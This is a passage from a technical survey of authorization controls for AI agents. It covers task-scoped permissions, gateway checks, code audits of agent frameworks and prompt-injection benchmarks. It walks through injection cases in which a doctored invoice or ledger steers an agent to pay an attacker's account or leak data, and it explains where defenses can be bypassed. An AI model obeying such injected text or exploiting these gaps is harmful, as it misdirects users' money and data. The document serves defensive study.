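A2A and AP2 define messages between parties, but a company also has to control what its own agent does between those messages. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, published a design for this in August 2026. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* bases permissions on the task instead of the agent.

Someone first writes a template that lists what a type of task may read, change and contact. When a task starts, the system grants only the permissions that are in the template and that both the user and the agent's service already have, subject to any further limits set by the data's owner. Nothing can expand these permissions during the task. A person can approve a risky action within them, but an action outside them requires a new task with its own authorization.

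Silverlock gives each task a credential that expires no later than the task does. The credential works only with a key that the runtime holds and the model never receives. The proof made with such a key doesn't cover the body of a request, so the runtime finalizes the complete request, including the recipient, before the policy check and then sends exactly that request.

Permissions can also shrink during a task, through a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet. Silverlock gives the example of an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. The agent can initially contact the processor and its support desk. When the report arrives, the runtime withholds it from the model until every checking component confirms that both routes are closed. One ledger contains an injected instruction to send the account history to the support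 desk, but by the time the model reads it, the agent can no longer contact the desk. The agent can still post the summary, which has a fixed format with no free text.

This resembles the older military secrecy rules more than Biba's integrity rules, because its main purpose is to stop secrets from leaving. It responds only to events listed in the policy in advance. It would stop a payment to X only if the template already restricted the payee, or if the policy listed opening an invoice as an event that removes the right to pay new accounts. Strict ceilings also cause problems for honest suppliers. If S really has moved to account X, the user can't simply approve the change during the task, and somebody has to authorize a new task.

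Silverlock doesn't claim to solve access control for agents that serve several people. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent that has read them for Alice could reveal them when it answers Bob. Restricting the agent to what both may see would prevent this, but would make it less useful to Alice. The paper gives a worked example but no test results. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in designs that put the checks in the network.

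### The Kubernetes reference architecture

Podala Narasimha's architecture, from October 2026, is for agents that maintain Kubernetes systems, which run programs across many machines. Such an agent might restart a failing program or change how many copies of it run. The architecture assumes that an attacker completely controls which tools the agent calls and with what arguments.

The gateway checks arguments as well as tool names, because the agent uses the same tool to run three copies of a program, which is routine, and to reduce it to zero copies, which shuts it down. The sample policy lets the agent read information within its assigned areas, requires approval for restarts in production and never allows the agent to reduce a program to zero copies.

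The Kubernetes API server, which carries out the changes, checks them again. This second check should still work if someone misconfigures the gateway or if the agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen credential. But the sample rules for this check apply only to accounts in the agents' own section of the system. Calls that pass through the gateway reach the API server under the tool servers' accounts, which are in a different section, so an operator who copied the sample unchanged would have no second check on those calls. Podala Narasimha calls the samples illustrative and specifies elsewhere that the rules should cover both kinds of account. Nobody has reported running the full design, though, which would normally reveal such a gap.

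When a call needs approval, the gateway holds it and shows an engineer the exact arguments, a preview of the change and the reason for it. The approval expires, and it is tied to a hash of the tool and its arguments, so the agent can't use it for a different action. But without a record that the approval has been used, the agent could repeat the same call until the approval expires.

Each agent and session also has budgets for tool calls, changes, model usage and spending. A circuit breaker hands the problem to a person if the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing, if the policy keeps blocking its calls, or if a change doesn't help. This is useful even without an attacker, since an agent might otherwise keep restarting a program when the problem is a broken database elsewhere.

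### Why a limit on each payment is not enough

Suppose the gateway allows payments of up to $500 and an attacker sends 40 invoices for $480 each. Every payment is below the limit, so the company could lose $19,200. A per-payment limit doesn't cap the total because it doesn't restrict the number of payments. A cumulative limit does cap the total, but its effect depends on what it counts.

| Limits | Payments that pass | Loss |
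|---|---|---|
| $500 per payment | 40 | $19,200 |
| Also $1,000 per calendar day for the whole company | 2 | $960 |
| The same daily limit, with invoices arriving just before and just after midnight | 4 | $1,920 |
| Also $1,000 per day for each of five agents, with no shared limit | 10 | $4,800 |

A limit over any 24-hour period prevents the doubling at midnight, and a budget shared across agents prevents the attacker from spreading invoices among them. The gateway also has to check and update the running total in one indivisible step, as in Chen's design. Even then, a $1,000 daily limit allows losses of $30,000 over 30 days if nobody notices. An attacker can also use up the budget in the morning and block payments to genuine suppliers for the rest of the day.

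Cloudflare (2026) announced wallets in August that will let agents pay for data and online services. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026), the wallets' spending controls limit individual payments, and the application has to limit the total across several payments. The wallet's balance also limits that total, because an agent with $10 in its wallet can't spend more than $10 unless someone adds money. This protection depends on keeping automatic top-ups out of the agent's control. When InfoQ reported on the wallets, users could only reserve a name for one.

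### Who can change the rules

The table shows where each design keeps the authorization state. Protocols leave more of it to developers than architectures do, partly because protocols have to work between companies with different policies.

| Design | Policy | Credentials | Approvals | Budgets | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, July 2026 | Authorization server and MCP server | Client holds a token for the MCP server, which holds separate ones for other services | User consents through the authorization server; some MCP servers also record consent for each client | Left to developers | Server operators; users can grant broader permissions |
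| A2A | Each agent's own implementation | Left to developers | Protocol defines the pause but not what the answer covers | Left to developers | Each agent's operator |
| AP2, first version | Conditions in the user's mandate | Separate credentials provider | User's signature on a cart or on advance conditions | Price limit in the mandate | User, by signing a new mandate |
| Agent Access Model | Task template and an access engine outside the model | Runtime holds the key that makes the task's credential usable | Person approves risky actions below the ceiling | None described | Policy owner, for future tasks only |
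| Kubernetes architecture | Policy engine behind the gateway, and the API server | Tool servers and a secret store | Gateway holds the call until a person approves it | Gateway | Team that runs the platform |

The model is not meant to write its own policy in any of these designs, but an agent can still influence the people who do. Silverlock proposes reviewing activity logs to find templates that are too broad or too narrow. If the system keeps refusing an action and tasks fail as a result, the review can recommend allowing that action. An attacker could cause such refusals deliberately, by repeatedly sending invoices that name X until payments to X look like a normal need that the template overlooked. Silverlock acknowledges this danger and requires a policy owner to approve every change. The owner has the same problem as a user asked to approve a single payment, except that a mistake would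 affect every later task that uses the template.

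## Code audits of agent frameworks

A developer who builds an invoice agent usually starts from a framework, a software library that contains the agent loop. Unless the developer adds more checks, the only checks on a payment are the ones in that library. Several popular frameworks publish their source code, so an auditor can read the code that runs between the model's tool call and the payment.

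### Three frameworks and one question

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit was limited to whether any code compares the actual argument values in a model's tool call with a policy before the call takes effect. To count, the check had to be deterministic and had to refuse the call if anything went wrong.

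By default, all three frameworks control which tools the model can see, but none authorizes the argument values passed to those tools. The audit lists the exact versions, so anyone can read the same code.

| Framework | Audited version | Default limit on tools | Default treatment of argument values |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Commits 00ad96c and bdb323e | Tools the developer registers | Usually checks their format, then runs the tool |
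| LlamaIndex | v0.14.23, commit 520aa4e | Tools the developer registers | Passes them to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Commits 0b4961f (classic) and f54c9e6 (main) | A fixed list of actions and the permissions of the API key | Forwards them to Stripe |

LangChain splits the model's output into a tool name and arguments, looks up the name among the registered tools, and runs the matching tool. LangGraph and LlamaIndex work similarly. LangChain also has callbacks, functions that a developer can attach to events in the loop, but a callback's return value doesn't reliably stop a tool call. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports the error to the model and continues, without treating it as a security event.

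The Stripe toolkit matters most because it moves money. Developers can usefully limit it with an API key that lacks permission to create refunds, for example. But if the key has that permission, the toolkit forwards whatever payment and refund amount the model supplies.

### Why a format check accepts account X

Suppose the payment tool's definition requires the account to be text and the amount to be a number. The framework then treats three calls like this:

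```
pay(account = "S", amount = 120)      accepted
pay(account = "X", amount = 120)      accepted
pay(account = "X", amount = "lots")   rejected
```

A type describes what kind of value an argument can have, so an attacker's account number passes the check just as a supplier's does. A stricter pattern, such as the right number of digits, doesn't help because the attacker's account is real. The developer could instead define the type as a fixed list of the company's supplier accounts, which would turn the format check into a simple authorization check, provided that the framework enforces the list and doesn't merely show it to the model.

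Tool names are also too coarse for this job. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a single tool on its server, `stripe_api_write`, handles refunds and many other changes. A user who lets an agent call that tool lets it make any of those changes that its credentials allow, so Stripe checks the action inside the call to decide whether to ask for confirmation.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool that changes the account receiving a merchant's payouts in a mock payment system. A fixed tool call stood in for the output of a manipulated model. LangChain ran the call, which redirected the merchant's payouts to the attacker. A similar test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

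The gap matters only if models make such calls. In a companion test of 27 models, the attacks presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized call 60.3% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 18.9%. Individual models ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, and one person wrote all the scenarios, so they are weak evidence of how often real agents misdirect money.

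### A second audit

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, August 2026) assessed LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP against eight requirements, including permissions that can only narrow as one agent delegates to another, quick revocation, and authorization decisions made outside the model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default. MCP did better because its rules tie tokens to a particular server and require that server to validate them, but it met most of the requirements only partly or not at all.

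Dantuluri and Sundi treat Mellafe Zuvic's result as corroboration, but the two audits overlap only on LangGraph, which is also the only framework for which Dantuluri and Sundi ran code. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read MCP's specification. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills the gap they describe. That is a reason to check their reading of the code, which anyone can do. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the three-framework audit as evidence that defaults lag behind research designs, but does not test those frameworks itself.

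### What developers can add

Mellafe Zuvic presented the audit's findings as places to strengthen the frameworks, not as vulnerabilities. The frameworks' documentation leaves this kind of check to the developer. The audit involved no attack on a live service and led to no CVE (an entry in the public catalog of security flaws).

It is reasonable for a general-purpose framework to ship without a payment policy, because the right policy depends on which accounts belong to a company's suppliers. Dantuluri and Sundi point out that none of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system. But a framework could block a payment tool from running until the developer supplies a policy. With the current defaults, if a developer forgets the check, the agent still works in testing but can pay an account that doesn't belong to a supplier.

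LangChain has suitable places to add an authorization check. LangChain's *wrap_tool_call* describes a hook that receives each tool call and the function that would run it. The developer's code could look up a payment's payee there and return a refusal instead of running the tool. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes an optional component that pauses selected calls so a person can decide on them. A developer can make the pause depend on the call's arguments, for example by pausing only when the payee is not on the supplier list.

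That component can let a payment through without approval in two ways. It pauses only for the tools that the developer lists, so if somebody later adds a payment tool without listing it, that tool runs without review. When the agent resumes after a pause, the component also repeats the test that determines whether to pause. Suppose the agent proposes a payment to X, which is not on the supplier list, and the reviewer rejects it. If somebody has meanwhile added X to the list, the test no longer requires a pause, and the payment goes through despite the rejection. LangChain warns developers that the test must return the same result both times.

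In LlamaIndex, a tool's author writes the confirmation step into the tool. The example in LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop* prompts with "Are you sure you want to proceed?" and continues if the answer is yes. This protects only the tools whose authors include such a step, and if a developer copied the question into a payment tool, it would not show the user the payee. LlamaIndex also suggests that another agent could supply the answer, which would return the decision to a model.

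Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* shows how a developer can use a hook that always pauses the agent before a refund and asks a person. MCP has a gap similar to the one in the frameworks. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that the protocol has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before it runs, and offers the company's governance toolkit as a way to add one.

### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also built a check of this kind, called ScopeGate. It sits between the model and the tools, uses no language model, and applies a policy that the company's staff write. Each call goes through these stages in order:

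1. The scope check refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list, including a misspelled name or a tool the model discovered for itself.
2. The permitted-values check compares each restricted argument with a list. If the policy restricts the payee to known suppliers, a payment to X stops here.
3. The money ceiling requires the amount to be an ordinary finite number between zero and a limit.
4. The idempotency check requires some calls to come with an idempotency key, an identifier for one intended operation that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request. The key has to come from the trusted runtime.
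5. Default denial means that a call runs only if it has passed every earlier stage. An error in any stage counts as a refusal.

ScopeGate runs its stages in order and returns the name of the first one that fails, which makes it easy to see why it refused a call. When Mellafe Zuvic sent it the same payout change that LangChain had carried out, ScopeGate refused the call at the second stage, and the tool never ran.

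The published algorithm has limits that a developer could easily miss. The second stage denies tools that the policy doesn't list, but it allows any argument that the policy doesn't restrict. If the policy lists the payment tool without restricting the payee, any payee passes. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so it doesn't cap the total. The fourth stage checks only that a key is present, so a separate check has to detect repeated keys.

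ScopeGate also has no record of what the user asked for. If the user wants to pay supplier S $120 and the agent proposes paying another listed supplier $480, the call passes every stage as long as the ceiling is at least $480. ScopeGate enforces the company's general rules. To enforce the user's request as well, the company would need something like a token for that particular payment.

### Keeping model output out of the policy

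ScopeGate trusts its lists completely, which is why Mellafe Zuvic allows no model output into the policy, even indirectly. If the model could extend the supplier list, the check would compare the model's output with more of the model's output. This can happen at several points:

- Before deployment, a company might have a model compile the supplier list from last year's invoices, one of which was fraudulent.
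- At the start of a conversation, the runtime might load permitted accounts from notes that the agent wrote in an earlier one.
- During a conversation, the runtime might refresh its policy from a shared folder or web address that the agent can change.

In each case ScopeGate would work as designed and approve the payment to X. Mellafe Zuvic also requires the policy to stay fixed throughout the conversation.

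These rules are right for the supplier list, but they are hard to follow in practice. A fixed policy conflicts with complete mediation, because an agent could keep paying a supplier mid-conversation after the company has removed it. A company could reasonably apply removals immediately and make additions wait, since removing a supplier can't give an attacker a new place to send money. Taken literally, the ban on model output also excludes any policy file that an employee drafted with a coding assistant.

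Progent lets a language model write the rules, with a partial safeguard. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, it uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, to identify changes that would expand the agent's privileges, and those changes need approval. This is more convenient than a ban, and it catches a rule that adds a new supplier, but a person must then judge whether the supplier is real.

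### How much the tests show

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate in several ways, always with mock payments.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 fixed unauthorized calls, including altered names, wrong data types, odd amounts and missing keys | 0 allowed |
| 40 iterations with an attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal | 0 of 29 unauthorized attempts allowed |
| Legitimate calls from two models, five each | 0 of 10 refused |
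| A payment agent running Latam-GPT, a Latin American model | 10 of 10 unauthorized payouts refused |

In the adaptive run, nine of the other 11 iterations were malformed attempts, and two were legitimate calls that ScopeGate allowed. The attacker was a single model, GLM-5.2.

These samples are very small. If each trial were an independent draw from the calls an agent might face, zero failures in *n* trials would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This upper limit is about 6% for 48 trials, 10% for 29 and 26% for 10.

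The trials weren't independent, and for a deterministic checker the variety of inputs matters more than their number. Refusing the same account ten times only repeats one comparison, so the Latam-GPT result mostly confirms that the model will attempt the payment. The 48 fixed calls are more informative because they exercise different parts of the code, but they cover only the mistakes their author thought of. Mellafe Zuvic lists timing attacks and attempts to corrupt the policy through other agents among the things left to test.

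The result for legitimate calls is the weakest because the calls all used the mock merchant's only approved account. How often a real company refused legitimate calls would depend mainly on how complete its supplier list is and how often suppliers change banks, and ten calls to a mock system can't measure that.

### Bugs in the checkers

The fixed tests did find a real error, in ScopeGate itself. An early prototype accepted "not a number", or NaN, as a payment amount. NaN is a special value that computers use for undefined results, such as zero divided by zero, and almost every comparison with it is false. The difference between the faulty check and the corrected one is easy to overlook:

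```
Faulty:     refuse if amount > ceiling
Corrected:  refuse unless amount is finite and 0 <= amount <= ceiling
```

With a ceiling of $500, the faulty version evaluates "NaN > 500", gets false and lets the call continue. The corrected version lets the call continue only if the amount tests as in range, and NaN fails that test. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. A bank would probably reject a payment of NaN, but ScopeGate is meant to stop bad calls before they reach the bank.

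The second example, *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), presents a Python library that offers the model only the tools permitted at the current step of a task. The library also gives each agent a budget. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget, so the two can't spend the same money.

Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, so an agent with a $100 budget that handed over −$50 ended up with $150. It also let agents keep running after they had used up their dollar budgets. Version 0.0.4 fixed both bugs and requires all amounts to be finite and at least zero. A manipulated agent could have exploited the negative-allowance bug only if the application let the model choose the allowance.

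Concordat is about 850 lines long. Its flaw was an ordinary one, a missing condition on a number, and someone other than its developer reported both bugs. The current library has 59 unit tests and passes strict type checking, but a type checker doesn't distinguish 50 from −50.

Anderson wanted the checking component to be small enough for people to analyze completely. These two cases support that advice, because each error was in a condition that a reader could find and a developer could fix in a line or two. They also show that a short program can be wrong, so somebody still has to do the analysis and include values that no honest caller would send.

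Even a large number of tests can miss errors if they all stop at the same check. Dantuluri and Sundi wrote an authorization broker of about 160 lines and report that it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Nearly every such token should fail the signature check, so the test provides very little evidence about the code that compares amounts and permissions afterwards. Both of the budget and amount errors were in code that makes such comparisons.

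### From source code to deployed agents

A framework's source code shows its default behavior, but not how many developers leave that default unchanged. For example, a company that uses a LangChain agent may have its own code check the supplier before the payment tool runs, and an auditor who reads only LangChain's code won't see that check.

The service an agent calls may also have checks. Mellafe Zuvic read the Stripe toolkit's public code but not the software on Stripe's servers, where the company now has several controls for agents. Customers can mark an API key as belonging to an agent, and Stripe's *API keys* states that such keys automatically come under approval rules. Refunds, payouts and outgoing payments by an agent need a reviewer's approval by default, according to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*. Administrators can set rules based on the amount, who is acting or the rate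 of requests. Stripe's MCP server was due to stop accepting ordinary API keys in December 2026 and accept only agent keys and OAuth.

A payout that the toolkit forwards unchecked may therefore still wait for a person. But the audit's demonstration changed the account that receives a merchant's money. Stripe lists bank account changes among the actions that *can* require approval, but not among its default rules for agents, although *API keys* says the defaults include "account configuration changes". Stripe's example conditions don't include a list of permitted payees, so the reviewer may have to recognize that X is wrong.

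Settings can matter as much as code. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, examined three coding agents in 13 configurations and worked out who had to take part in each of 599 actions, such as deleting a file outside the project. In OpenAI's Codex, the model alone could complete 53% of the actions in the two modes that use a reviewer, and all of them in Full Access mode. An audit of Codex's code could correctly report a review mechanism that a user has switched off.

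A restriction can also be switched on but have no effect on what the agent can do. OpenCode has a planning mode that blocks its normal file-editing tool. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could still do the same 537 actions as in its ordinary mode, because it kept access to a shell. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the shell, and its agent could do only 76 actions. An auditor who looked only for a block on the editing tool might rate OpenCode's two modes differently, though they permit the same actions.

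Running the code catches some problems that reading it misses. Kodathala and colleagues audited how runtimes handle approval and marked which results came from experiments and which from reading. Automated reading can miss vulnerabilities too. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that Agent Audit, a tool that analyzes an agent's code and deployment files without running it, identified no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a program for building agents. *AgentLens* also notes that harmless model output can lead to an unsafe operation, while a guardrail can stop harmful output before it does anything. To find out which of these happens with a particular payment, a company has to send it, with mock money, through the system it actually runs.

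## Benchmark tests of authorization outside the model

Researchers run such trials on a large scale with benchmarks, sets of simulated tasks and attacks that anyone can repeat. A benchmark for agents has to measure usefulness as well as security, because a gateway that refuses every payment would stop every attack but also block legitimate invoices from being paid. Progent, FIDES and AgentCap were each tested on one or both of two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent.

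### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency, a bank, and an office with email, calendars and files. Each simulation has its own data and tools to read or change that data. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Within each simulation, the benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task.

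| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks in 2024 | Pairs in 2024 | Pairs in version 1.2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

The total grew because a US government version, described in *agentdojo inspect*, added workspace attacks that steal data in bulk. UK Government BEIS's *AgentDojo*, a guide to a later version, lists 14 workspace injection tasks, up from six. Workspace tasks now make up 59% of the pairs and banking tasks 15%, so an overall score is weak evidence about payments. Scores from different versions are also hard to compare.

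AgentDojo's simulated data has gaps in places where a stranger could write, such as the body of an email. The benchmark fills them with instructions to carry out the attacker's goal. It has a list of the tool calls that each user task requires, so it can put the instructions where the agent will read them. It also gives the agent each injection task as an ordinary request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out. This shows whether the agent is able to do what the attacker wants.

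Ordinary code scores each run by comparing the simulated data before and after, for example to check whether money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

### Computing the scores

Suppose a developer tests an agent on the banking suite. Without any planted text, the agent completes 12 of the 16 user tasks, so its benign utility is 12/16, or 75%. The developer then runs all 144 pairs and gets these results:

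| | Attacker's goal met | Attacker's goal not met |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | 18 | 90 |
| User's task not completed | 18 | 18 |

The attack success rate is (18 + 18)/144, or 25%. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects, which here is 90/144, or 62.5%. A looser count of every run that completed the user's task gives 108/144, or 75%.

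Some published results must use the looser count. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report an attack success rate of 45.63% and utility under attack of 73.61% for an undefended agent running GPT-4o. These add up to 119%, so at least 19% of the runs counted as a success for both the user and the attacker. An agent that pays the user's bill and also sends money to the attacker can therefore still score well on utility under attack.

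### How InjecAgent works

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the instructions cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a front door, and 32 steal private data.

Each user request comes with a prepared tool response, such as reviews of a dentist, with a gap for the attacker's text. The test starts after the agent has made the right tool call and received this response, and it scores what the agent does next. A data theft attack succeeds only if the agent fetches the private data and then sends it to the attacker. GPT-4 makes up this data.

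InjecAgent counts the calls that an agent attempts, because its tests don't change any real or simulated accounts. It reports one attack success rate among valid outputs and another among all outputs, because some models produce output that can't be classified as a successful or failed attack. If 100 of the 1,054 runs succeed for the attacker and 54 are unusable, the rates are 10% (100/1,000) and 9.5% (100/1,054), respectively.

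InjecAgent is quicker to run than a full simulation, but it provides less information about usefulness. Zhan and colleagues rated the relevance and clarity of the agents' answers, while AgentDojo checks whether the agent completed the task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built 51 attack-free cases from the 17 requests to measure utility.

### Progent: rules for every call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a rule check between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments. Rules for the invoice might look like this:

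```
forbid pay when amount > 5000
allow  pay when account == "S" and amount <= 120
```

Progent applies the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default it then returns an explanation to the agent, which can continue with the rest of the task.

In Progent, people can write general rules that apply to every task. A language model writes the rules for a particular task from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has read any untrusted text. But the agent may learn something during the task that calls for different rules, such as the name of the person who should receive a message. Progent then has a model decide, without seeing the tool's output, whether the rules might need to change. If so, a model reads the output and proposes new rules.

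An attacker can influence that proposal. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output could lead the update to loosen the restrictions. Progent's solver, the program that compares old and new rules, guards against this. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

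```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Any other change needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

The protection this gives the invoice depends on the first policy. If the user asks to pay S $120, the first policy can name S, and the solver will flag any attempt to add account X. If the user says only "pay this invoice", the model might write a first policy that allows payments to any account. After reading the invoice, it could propose allowing payments only to X. The solver would accept this automatically, because X was already permitted and the new policy allows fewer calls. To prevent this, the first policy has to block all payments until a trusted source supplies the payee.

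Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% when GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the rules. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the system automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The first policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so much of the protection came from rules written before the agent read anything hostile. Attack success ranged from 1% to just under 5%, depending on which model wrote the rules.

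With a person reviewing the rules, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to approve after the first policy. But Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would refuse any expansion that added a malicious address, and a real reviewer may not recognize such an address.

Shi and colleagues also left out two travel attacks that try to make the agent prefer a particular hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel's listing could lie in it without any prompt injection. It is fair not to expect a tool check to stop these attacks, but leaving them out makes the 1.0% hard to compare with results that include them.

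### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, the label-checking design from Microsoft mentioned earlier. FIDES uses one label for whether data is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

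A doctored invoice that arrives by email would pass through FIDES like this:

1. The user asks the agent to pay the invoice. FIDES treats the request as trusted, so the conversation starts out trusted.
2. The email tool returns the message. Code wrapped around the tool labels the body of the email untrusted.
3. FIDES stores the body in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The conversation is still trusted because the model hasn't read the email.
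4. The model opens the variable to find the account number. The email's text enters the conversation, and FIDES changes the conversation's label to untrusted.
5. The model requests a payment to X. This call gets the conversation's label, so it is untrusted too.
6. The policy allows only trusted calls to the payment tool, so FIDES refuses before any money moves.

The model can also get the account number without reading the email. It can have a separate model, which has no tools, find the number and store it in another variable. The agent then passes that variable to the payment tool. This call is trusted because nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make it, but the account number is still untrusted.

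Costa and colleagues' general rule for important actions requires both the call and its arguments to be trusted, so it would also block this payment. Their benchmark rule for payments does not check the labels on arguments, so it would allow the payment to X even though FIDES had correctly labeled the account number. No attack in their test succeeded this way, but a company that pays invoices would need the stricter rule.

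### FIDES results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the benchmark's strongest attack against GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off and none with them on.

AgentDojo's own code counted three successful attacks against the full system. Costa and colleagues inspected the apparent successes for all the agents they tested and reclassified some of them. In one Slack task, for example, the code counted an attempted call as a success even though the policy had blocked it. Other reclassified attacks had effects that the policy allowed, such as adding a calendar event with no other participants. The zero that Costa and colleagues report therefore means that no attack broke the policy.

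The loss in utility varied widely between suites. The table gives the percentage of user tasks the agents completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs. The agents with "whole-conversation labels" have the same kind of policy checks as FIDES, but they cannot hide untrusted data in variables.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
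| GPT-4o, whole-conversation labels | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, no policy checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, whole-conversation labels | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completes more tasks than agents that label the whole conversation, on average 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. This shows that hiding data in variables helps. But a company that has no checks yet would compare FIDES with the unprotected agent, and task completion in banking falls from 98.8% with that agent to 52.5% with FIDES.

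Switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised FIDES's score by 27 points on travel tasks but by less than four on banking tasks. Many travel failures came from GPT-4o using FIDES's variables badly, which a better model can fix. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES's policy requires it to refuse when the file is untrusted, no matter which model it uses.

Utility scores can also count lucky guesses as successes. One version of the agent could never open hidden data, yet it completed some tasks that were meant to require that data. In a banking task about the price of a New Year's gift, it couldn't read the payment descriptions, so it guessed that the only payment on January 1 was for the gift.

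### AgentCap: a signed token for each call

AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's design, issues a short-lived signed token for each tool call. Software between the agent and its tools requests the token. A policy engine decides whether to issue it, and a gateway checks it before running the tool. The token has 13 fields, shown here with example values for the invoice:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
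| Token identifier | 4821 |
| Agent | Invoice agent |
| Action | Write |
| Resource | Bank transfers |
| Declared purpose | Pay a bill |
| Session | 17 |
| Agent's trust score at issue | 0.8 |
| Time of issue | 10:00:00 |
| Expiry | 10:00:30 |
| Number of calls allowed | 1 |
| Prerequisites | Permission to check the balance |
| Groups for forbidden combinations | Financial changes |
| Reference to the audit record | 9034 |

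None of these fields contains the payee or the amount. AgentCap checks the payee when it issues the token and then relies on its own software to send the same call to the gateway. This is safe if the agent can't tamper with that software, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume. A token with a hash of the exact action, like Chen's, would still protect the payment if something changed the call along the way.

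The policy engine issues a token only if the request meets seven conditions, which it checks in this order:

1. AgentCap has not put the agent in a sandbox, which it does after repeated suspicious behavior.
2. The requested tool is in the policy's catalog.
3. The protected arguments come from acceptable sources.
4. The policy permits the declared purpose for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
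6. The agent already holds a valid token for every prerequisite in the same session.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to private data together with a way to send it out.

The third condition matters most for the invoice. The policy's author lists the arguments to protect, such as the payee, and marks the user's request and selected data fields as trusted. AgentCap records which values came from which sources. If X appears only in the invoice, AgentCap refuses the token. If the user typed S and the invoice also contains S, the payment can continue, because S also came from a trusted source. The sample banking policy protects the payee but not the amount, so an invoice from S for too large an amount would pass this check.

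The fifth condition can block an agent's payments after one mistake. By default an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refused request multiplies the score by 0.7, so a single refusal lowers it to 0.56. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. Each normal action closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1, so the agent would need about 79 normal actions before it could make payments again. A company would probably want to set a lower threshold or let a person restore the score.

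An agent can also delegate a token to another agent in the same session if the policy allows it. With *a* for the action, *r* for the resource, *b* for the number of calls, *e* for the expiry time and *d* for how many more times the token can be delegated, the new token (marked with a prime) must satisfy:

```
a′ = a     r′ = r     b′ ≤ b     e′ ≤ e     d′ < d
```

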